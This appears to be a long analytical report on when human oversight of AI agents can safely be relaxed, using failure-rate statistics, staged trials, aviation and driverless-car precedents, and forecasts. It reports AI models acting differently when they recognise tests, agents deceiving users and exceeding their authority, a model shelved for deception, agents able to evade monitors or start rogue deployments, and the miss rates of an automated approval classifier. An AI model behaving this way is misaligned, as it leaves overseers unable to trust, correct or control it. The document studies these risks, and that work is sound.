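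For strategic failures, the failure rate when the agent expects a check, q, can be very different from the rate when it doesn't, r. After 3,000 clean supervised runs, the company can be 95% confident that q is at most 0.1%, but it has learned nothing about r, which could be 0.1% or 50%. A million more supervised runs would lower the limit on q without reducing the uncertainty about r.

A good record can even raise the probability that an agent misbehaves strategically. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that an agent is reliable, a 49% probability that it often makes random errors, and a 1% probability that it misbehaves only when nobody is checking. A long clean record rules out frequent random errors. The probability of strategic misbehaviour then rises from 1% to about 2%, because a strategic agent would have produced the same clean record as a reliable one.

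Tests with the controls off measure r only if the agent doesn't recognize them as tests. For example, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times as high. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

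OpenAI's own simulation partly addresses this doubt. Astra and Sol each continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal records. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, defined as actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

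However, this removes only the awareness that the models wrote down. The monitor also used their written reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal it. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's failures as of Sol's, the true failure rate would hardly have changed between the two models. This is a greater concern for subtle misbehaviour than for open destruction, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognize from the actions alone.

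An agent's awareness that it is being tested can also make its measured failure rate too high. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacked these targets partly because it had noticed that they were simulated.

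### What METR concluded about agents inside four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR examined whether the agents had the means to cause harm, whether they had a motive to try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

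METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

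When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how often a model misbehaves. Its most reassuring conclusion was based on limits to what the agents could do, which don't depend on whether they were behaving well for the assessors. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable, so an assessment from March may not apply to December's models.

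The study also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn silently, and they could redact confidential information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Other evidence about unsupervised behaviour

Besides counting failures, evaluators can test the controls against a model told to defeat them. If the controls that would remain can stop a capable agent trying its best, they will probably also stop one that tries only when it expects no check. OpenAI tested its monitors this way and found that Astra could sometimes evade them when instructed to, which is a reason to keep other controls alongside the monitors.

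OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists adversarial audits and monitoring during training. A model may write down its thoughts about graders early in training and stop doing so later, so OpenAI compares this reasoning at different points in training. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) instead of its written reasoning.

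None of these methods gives a company a value for r to put into the formula. They can make strategic failure seem more or less likely, or limit the damage it could do.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets an assessor combine failure rates with other evidence. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes working towards them for AI. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also says, though, that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

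A safety case for ending the review of the 95,000 other tasks might contain four main claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure costs about $1,000 | Past incidents and the limits on the agent's credentials | A task that gives the agent access to something irreversible |
| There are at most 10.5 failures a month | One month's reviews and a random audit | Failures that auditors can't recognize |
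| The agent behaves the same without review | Little direct evidence | Misbehaviour that starts when review ends |
| The company would notice an increase quickly | Planted failures and continued audits | Damage that appears only months later |

The third claim is the weakest, and no amount of evidence for the second can make up for it. The company could instead limit the damage in case the third claim is false. A limit of $1,000 per task wouldn't be enough, because an agent that failed on every task would still cost $95 million a month. A limit of $10,000 a day on total payments would cap losses from payments at about $300,000 a month whatever the agent's motives, provided ordinary software enforces it.

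A case for relaxing a control can be weak even if each of its claims is well supported. If the case depends on four claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Some AI companies tie safeguards and releases to test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely.

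When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended its monitoring to all external use involving tools, even though the new model had received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor in the simulation. A rate of 34 in 54,218 would still mean about 630 flags for a provider running a million similar tasks a day, and the new model could do more damage when it failed.

Later that month, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model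 showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

The decision shows that test results can stop a release despite the commercial cost. It is less useful as a model for other companies, because Jain's description of the bar, as given in Beaumont's report, contains no number. A company deciding whether to relax a control should write down the acceptable failure rate before testing, or it may be tempted to adjust the rate to fit the result.

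OpenAI also had a conflict of interest because it was making a decision about its own product. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A department that pays for reviewers has the same conflict on a smaller scale when it decides whether they are still necessary.

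### Where the law requires human oversight

For some uses, the law requires human oversight however low the measured failure rate is. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use and intervene or stop them. High-risk uses include screening job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not usually count as high-risk.

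These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Because the amendments only postponed the oversight duty, a company that drops human review of hiring decisions now may have to bring some form of it back within a year.

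The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A measured failure rate can therefore influence the form of oversight. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

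### Could a measured failure rate ever be enough?

Some researchers treat high-stakes autonomy as an engineering target that agents could eventually reach. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues recommend that companies set reliability thresholds for each kind of use and retest agents regularly, since a model update can make them less reliable. They also suggest certifying agents against reliability targets, as aviation does. For unsupervised critical work, they give the same range as in their post, 99.9% to 99.999%.

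That range is too wide to show whether the company in this section's opening example can drop review. Its agent already succeeds on 99.9% of irreversible tasks, yet without review the failures would cost $1 million a month. Review costs more than it saves only when the success rate is above about 99.998%. Showing a rate of 99.999% with 95% confidence would take 300,000 tasks without a failure, which is five years of the company's irreversible work.

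There is also a good argument for relying on measured rates despite their limits. The alternative is to rely on controls whose own failure rates companies often haven't measured. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything provides less protection than an agent with a long, well-audited record.

The opposing view is that no measured failure rate can justify removing the last control over an agent that could do catastrophic harm. Butler and Finelli's argument about the limits of testing supports this view even for ordinary software. Strategic failure strengthens it, because more testing doesn't help if the agent can tell when someone is checking. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on a test of whether it would attack forbidden targets does not show that it would respect every limit in real use.

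The opposing view seems right for agents with broad access, at least until researchers can verify how a model behaves when it doesn't expect to be checked. But it seems too strict for narrow jobs with limited losses. If ordinary software stops an agent from paying out more than $10,000 a day in refunds, and the agent can't do anything else irreversible, the company could reasonably end human review based on a good record. If the agent had behaved well only because it expected review, the company would lose at most $10,000 for each day it took to notice.

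## Relaxing controls in stages and restoring them

A company can't be sure how an agent and its users will behave without a control until it removes the control. It can limit the potential harm by first relaxing the control for a small part of the work, and by deciding in advance what would make it restore the control. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades, and AI companies are now trying it with agents.

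### The procedure

Suppose the company in the previous section's example wants to stop reviewing the 95,000 tasks a month in which its agent can't do anything irreversible. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Pick the narrowest control on the most reversible tasks. Dropping approval for edits to draft invoices, which staff can undo from the version history, is a safer start than dropping human review in general.
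2. Relax the control for a small, random share of those tasks, such as 5%. The rest serve as a comparison. If people are likely to work differently without the control, it is better to pick 5% of the users.
3. Keep auditing. At first, the company can check every task in the trial after the work has taken effect, which saves the waiting time but not the reviewers' time.
4. Write down the stopping rule before the trial: what counts as a harmful action, how many end the trial, and who has the authority to end it.
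5. Widen only on evidence, first to more of the same tasks and then to slightly riskier ones, relaxing one control at a time.
6. Restore the control when a named trigger occurs. Triggers might include a certain number of harmful actions, a single severe one, a new model, or a month in which nobody did the audits.

The company must also stay able to restore the control. A trigger is of little use if the reviewers have left and nobody maintains the approval software.

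### A trial that can stop early

Suppose the company would tolerate 1 harmful action in 10,000 tasks but not 1 in 1,000. With a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, it can check the record after every task without raising its chance of a wrong decision. It keeps a running score:

score = F × ln(p₁/p₀) + C × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

F is the number of tasks with a harmful action, C is the number of clean tasks, p₀ is the tolerable rate and p₁ the intolerable one. Here each harmful action adds 2.303 to the score and each clean task subtracts 0.0009. For about a 5% chance of each type of error, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The company accepts the lower rate if the score falls to −2.944 and ends the trial if it rises to +2.944.

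| Harmful actions so far | Trial ends if they all occur within | Company accepts the lower rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,270 tasks |
| 1 | Never | 5,830 tasks |
| 2 | The first 1,850 tasks | 8,390 tasks |
| 3 | The first 4,400 tasks | 10,940 tasks |

Each harmful action adds about 2,560 tasks to the number needed. The 3,270 clean tasks are slightly more than the 3,000 that a fixed-length test needs to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The extra 270 are needed so that the test can be stopped at any time.

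An agent that causes harm in 1 task out of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the trial, and will typically cause two or three harmful actions before it ends. Passing doesn't prove that an agent's rate is as low as 1 in 10,000, because an agent with a rate of 1 in 2,600 passes slightly more than half the time.

Only audited tasks count toward the trial. A 5% share of the company's work is 4,750 tasks a month, so a trial with no failures takes about three weeks if auditors check every task and three and a half months if they check one in five. Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors recognize them all.

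After the trial, the company needs a trigger for restoring the control, such as two harmful actions within 1,850 audited tasks of each other. Suppose it has relaxed the control for all 95,000 monthly tasks and audits 2% of them, or 1,900 a month. If the agent's rate of harmful actions stayed at 1 in 10,000 tasks, this trigger would cause a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate jumped to 1 in 1,000, the company would notice after about five weeks on average, by which time the agent would have taken more than 100 harmful actions. This delay is a good reason to begin with reversible tasks and to treat customer complaints as a trigger too.

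### Twin-engine airliners

In the United States, a 1953 rule kept airliners with two or three engines within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, so that they could land if an engine failed. Three-engine airplanes became exempt in 1964. The control was expensive for airlines. A twin-engine Boeing 767 flying from Boston to Paris burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than a three-engine rival, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader.

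The FAA relaxed the limit on how far twin-engine airplanes may fly from an airport in stages (FAA, 2007). It allowed 75 minutes of flying time in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes, but only in the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule provided for longer distances. The required engine shutdown rates come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column is a calculation for an eight-hour flight, assuming engines fail independently.

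| Flying time from an airport | Highest engine shutdown rate | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| Up to 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 52 million flights |
| Over 180 minutes (here 240) | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 156 million flights |

The calculation is

P(both engines fail) ≈ (16 × r) × (r × T)

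where r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T is the time to the nearest airport in hours. Two engines run for 16 engine-hours in an eight-hour flight, so 16 × r is the chance that one of them shuts down, and r × T is the chance that the other fails before the airplane lands. Because r appears twice, the distance could grow by half between 1985 and 1988 while the permitted risk fell by about three quarters.

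Regulators counted shutdowns of single engines, which are common enough to measure, so they never had to observe the catastrophe. An airplane and engine type normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide before approval, and at the 180-minute rate about five shutdowns would occur in that time. The manufacturer has to investigate their causes and list the corrections.

Airlines also needed their own approval. Under the basic route in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), an airline needs 12 months of experience with the airplane before flying at 120 minutes, and 12 more months at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The stated aim is to "preclude and protect". Better maintenance makes a diversion less likely, while fuel reserves, fire suppression and nearby airports protect the passengers if one happens.

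After granting approval, the FAA watches each type's shutdown rate across the world fleet. If the rate exceeds the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval.

Extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half of its 1980s level. Defense Daily put the fleet's rate at about one shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours, or one in roughly 6,200 eight-hour flights.

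As engines improved, other dangers became relatively more important. The FAA notes that 33 of 73 losses of cabin pressure at cruising altitude on one manufacturer's airplanes occurred on models with more than two engines. It therefore extended many of the precautions for twin-engine airplanes to long flights by passenger airplanes with more than two engines. These precautions had not previously applied to those airplanes because regulators had focused on engine failure.

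### Evidence after a change of model, tool or users

The aviation rules also limit how much evidence can carry over to a new design. The FAA may accept experience on another airplane in place of some of the 250,000 hours, but a significant portion must come from the new one. A manufacturer can also qualify with 15,000 hours if it adds extensive design reviews and ground tests. Since the Boeing 777, approval has been possible without service experience, but it requires much more testing.

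For an agent, a new model is the equivalent of a new engine. Suppose the old model had a well-established rate of 1 harmful action in 10,000 tasks, and the company sees a 95% chance that the new model is as good and a 5% chance that something went wrong and the rate is 1 in 100. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,680

Almost all of the risk comes from the unlikely bad case, and a longer record with the old model wouldn't reduce it. But a large deterioration can be detected in relatively few tasks. If the new model completes 300 tasks without a failure, the chance of the bad case falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and the expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 7,900. It therefore makes sense to restore the control at every model change, run a short trial, and then relax the control faster than the first time.

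If an agent that could only draft payments gains a tool for sending them, its record provides little evidence about how reliably it will send them. The record may still be good evidence about its other work, unless the tool changes how the agent does that work. New users also give new kinds of instructions, so an agent that engineers have used safely may fail more often for salespeople who describe the same job more vaguely.

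Some evidence still holds after a model update because it doesn't depend on the model. A spending limit in ordinary software still works, and the company can still test with the same planted failures, audit instructions and records of past tasks. But the share of harmful actions that reviewers or monitors catch may change, because a new model can make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Cars without safety drivers

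Developers of self-driving cars first tested them with a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel and could take over. Waymo removed this control one city at a time. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the road safety research institute IIHS, Waymo opened driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

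The early crash record was too short to justify these steps by itself. Waymo (2023) counted two crashes serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers have about four per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But with only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. Waymo says it approves each software release through a safety framework, backed by a safety case, and later uses crash statistics to check whether that process works.

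Those statistics are now much stronger. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to compare death rates. But that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

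Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used public crash reports that others can check. The human figures leave out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for time of day, and it has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

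IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to police. It had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company published its mileage. They warned that the federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

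On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her too, and she was seriously injured. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver, with no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the regulator had restored the old control without banning the cars.

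The regulator suspended Cruise after finding that its cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It didn't base the suspension on a crash rate. KQED reports that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. It seems right to restore controls on agents for a similar reason. If a company discovers that its agent or its supplier has been hiding failures, it can no longer rely on the record that justified relaxing the control.

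The stages were disputed before the accident. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city had asked another state regulator to require safety standards before letting driverless services expand, and to allow that expansion in increments.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most of these requests with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were approving 93% of requests, and many had stopped reading them closely.

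Auto mode relaxes the control most where mistakes are easiest to undo. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since users can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a second Claude model that blocks or allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

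A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those cases. Anthropic published the error rates for both passes together:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

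If 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous, at these rates it would stop about 8 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless ones. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

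After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code restores the human control and goes back to asking a person. If no person is available, it stops.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a wider release of auto mode, which the company's own staff already used by default. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, while large organizations still had to switch it on. In October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

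To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The study also estimates how much human approval adds once the automated check is in place. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both controls would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Real developers might well do better than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk.

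Data from real sessions suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have chosen differently. The percentages also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

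Outside testers found further weaknesses. In a test by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a separate test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many risky changes in that test were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. The contrast with Anthropic's figures suggests that a company should test the classifier on its own kind of work before relying on it.

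Anthropic's release followed much of the staged procedure, since it started with the company's own staff and kept a way to return to human approval. But Anthropic does not say in either of its articles what rate of harmful actions would lead it to make manual approval the default again. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer companies plan to remove review

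While Anthropic was removing approval prompts, other companies seem to have become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among organizations that use autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

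The August figure combines the 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards allowing them. The drop could therefore be due more to abandoned plans than to restored controls.

The survey was also small. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, so random error alone is about 9 percentage points either way. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people responded in each month. More of the August group had the final say on AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the share among those decision-makers also fell, from 88% to 61%.

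Plumb found no evidence of what caused the change. One possible reason is that respondents had experienced failures that testing missed. Of those whose organizations test AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one system pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers within the past year.

### Where the precedents don't carry over

An engine type changes little for years, so its earlier record stays relevant as more data comes in. The basic route to 180-minute flights took an airline two years. AI models are replaced more quickly. Anthropic tested auto mode with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by November the current version was Fable 5.2. At that pace, a one-year trial would outlast several models. A company can ask its supplier to keep the same version available for longer, but then it also keeps that version's known faults.

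Twin-engine flights also depend on the engines failing independently. The 2007 rule protects this independence by limiting work on the same part of both engines during a single maintenance visit. Two copies of one model lack this separation. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model like the agent, though it receives different information.

The use of airplanes also changed slowly. Thirty years passed between the first 75-minute flights and the rule for flights beyond 180 minutes, so regulators had time to notice new problems. But people can start giving agents harder work within weeks of a successful trial, and the failure rate measured in the trial then no longer applies.

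Finally, an AI agent, unlike an engine, may behave better when it is being watched. Relaxing controls in stages therefore gives little protection against strategic failures, so limits on what the agent can damage should stay in place even after the last stage.

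## Forecasts of when controls could become unnecessary

People who ask when AI agents will stop needing external controls may mean when companies will remove the controls, when removing them will be safe, when someone could show that it is safe, or when the law will allow it. These dates can be years apart and fall in any order.

### Four questions with different dates

Waymo could legally open its driverless service in 2020, several years before crash statistics could show that its cars injured fewer people than human drivers did. The cars may already have been safer in 2020, but they hadn't driven enough miles for anyone to prove it. Cruise also had a permit, but the regulator later found its cars unsafe.

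The law can also get stricter. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated hiring decisions, and the AI Act's postponed oversight duties will add further requirements from December 2027.

It may never become possible to show that controls on agents can be removed safely, even if they can. Suppose every model from a supplier takes a harmful action in far fewer than 1 in a million tasks. A company with 100,000 tasks a month needs 30 months without a failure to show this in real use. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the company will never have 30 months of data on any one model. Simulated tasks would be faster, but the company would have to show that they resemble its real work.

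Companies can remove controls without waiting for such evidence. Anthropic removed approval prompts for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default.

### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will agents still need oversight in 2030?" is not a usable forecasting question, because two people could agree on everything that had happened by 2030 and still give different answers. One might think that agents need oversight as long as they ever fail, and the other that they need it only if it saves more than it costs. A usable question names the control, the kind of work, the failure, the rate, the exposure, the source that will settle it and the deadline. Here are two usable replacements:

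| | Will companies drop approval? | Will anyone show that dropping it is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Human approval of each change before it takes effect | Human approval of each change before it takes effect |
| Domain | Agents that change companies' live systems | Agents with permission to delete production data |
| Failure | Not needed | A deletion that nobody authorized |
| Rate | At least 50% of organizations with autonomous agents have dropped approval for some changes | At most 1 in a million, with 95% confidence |
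| Exposure | Organizations, each counted once | Tasks completed without human approval |
| Source | VentureBeat's survey or, if that ends, another survey of at least 100 such organizations | A published audit by an organization independent of the developer |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |

Forecasters can start on the question about companies with VentureBeat's August survey, in which 32% of organizations already allowed some changes without human approval. The answer to the audit question would be yes if an audit found three million tasks without a failure. A no would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that agents still delete too much or that nobody paid for an audit. A forecaster can consistently answer yes about the companies and no about the audit by predicting that companies will drop approval without proof.

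The definition of the control needs the most care. If the question requires only that a person approve each change, clicking "approve" without reading counts as oversight. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. Its researchers warn that users without these can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. A careful question would therefore count an approval only if the person can see the action and stop it before it takes effect.

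### Existing forecasts

Forecasting platforms have some questions on these subjects, but few people have answered them. Metaculus combines its users' estimates, and on Manifold people bet with play money.

- Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025) covers bans in any OECD country before 2030. In October 2025, 10 forecasters put the chance at 28%.
- Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* is about METR's tasks and an OpenAI model of GPT-4.1's scale. In August 2026, the estimate from 2 forecasters was 21 July 2027.
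- Metaculus' question of the same name (2025) for a Google model of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scale had a single forecaster in August 2025, with a median of 18 July 2029.
- Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* requires METR to estimate at least 80% success on tasks of three hours or more during 2026. In April 2026, the odds from 70 traders were 86%.
- Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had 63 traders in March 2026. They gave 17% or 18% each to under 3 months, 3 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4, and 4 to 4.5 months.

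Forecasts from only one or two people provide little evidence. The two 8-hour questions also cover only models of a fixed scale, so they measure how efficient models become, not when the best model will reach 8 hours.

The 3-hour question can only be settled by a figure from METR. Naam's estimate for September's best models is about 27 hours at 80% success, far above the threshold, but it doesn't count. One trader was betting that the question would end without an answer because METR might not publish a figure once its tasks had become too easy.

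The question closest to the removal of oversight is on Manifold, and it is about whether a leading AI company will publicly say that it trusts an agent to manage $10 million worth of computing on its own. Its background mentions a proposal by Chan and colleagues to track "AI permission lists", which set out what an AI system may do without a person. Such lists, if published, would be a good source for settling questions about removal. None of these questions is about how often agents cause harm.

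### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, a Manifold user informally polled METR's staff early in 2026 about the 50% horizon at the end of the year. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. If METR's November result of about a work week counts, both answers are yes, and the scores are 0.10 and 0.50. Whether it counts is debatable, because METR changed its tasks in between.

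Judging a forecaster takes many questions, because even a good forecaster will score badly on some. Events with a 29% chance should happen 29% of the time. A question about 2030 gives no feedback for years, so it helps to ask the same question for the end of 2027 and 2028 as well.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have a mixed record. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. But in January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The horizon had reached about 40 hours by November.

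### Extrapolating the time horizon

A simple extrapolation gives dates for very high success rates. It starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, about the work week that Faisal reports, and doubles it every 3.6 months. The two curves from the section on long tasks then give the 50% horizon an agent needs in order to succeed at a rate S on tasks of length t:

constant hazard: T50 = t × ln(0.5) / ln(S)

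logistic curve: T50 = t × (S / (1 − S))^(1/β)

The number of months until the horizon gets there is

months = 3.6 × log₂(T50 / 40 hours)

For one-hour tasks, with the slope β = 0.815 that fits GPT-5's first estimates, the results are:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Curve | 50% horizon required | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Constant hazard | 693 hours | 15 | February 2028 |
| 99.9% | Logistic | 4,790 hours | 25 | December 2028 |
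| 99.9999% | Constant hazard | 693,000 hours | 51 | February 2031 |
| 99.9999% | Logistic | 23 million hours | 69 | August 2032 |

By the same curves, today's agents should succeed on 98.3% of one-hour tasks under constant hazard and 95.3% under the logistic curve. Each additional nine of reliability takes 12 months under constant hazard and about 15 under the logistic curve.

The extrapolated horizon in the last row is also far too long to measure. A task of 23 million hours would take one person more than 11,000 years of full-time work, so nobody could write such a task or time a person on it.

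### If the trend bends

The doubling time affects the dates more than anything else in the formula. METR's original estimate was seven months. The table gives the months until each success rate at that pace, at the current pace, and at twice the current pace:

| Doubling time | 99.9%, constant hazard | 99.9%, logistic | 99.9999%, constant hazard | 99.9999%, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 7 | 12 | 25 | 34 |
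| 3.6 months | 15 | 25 | 51 | 69 |
| 7 months | 29 | 48 | 99 | 134 |

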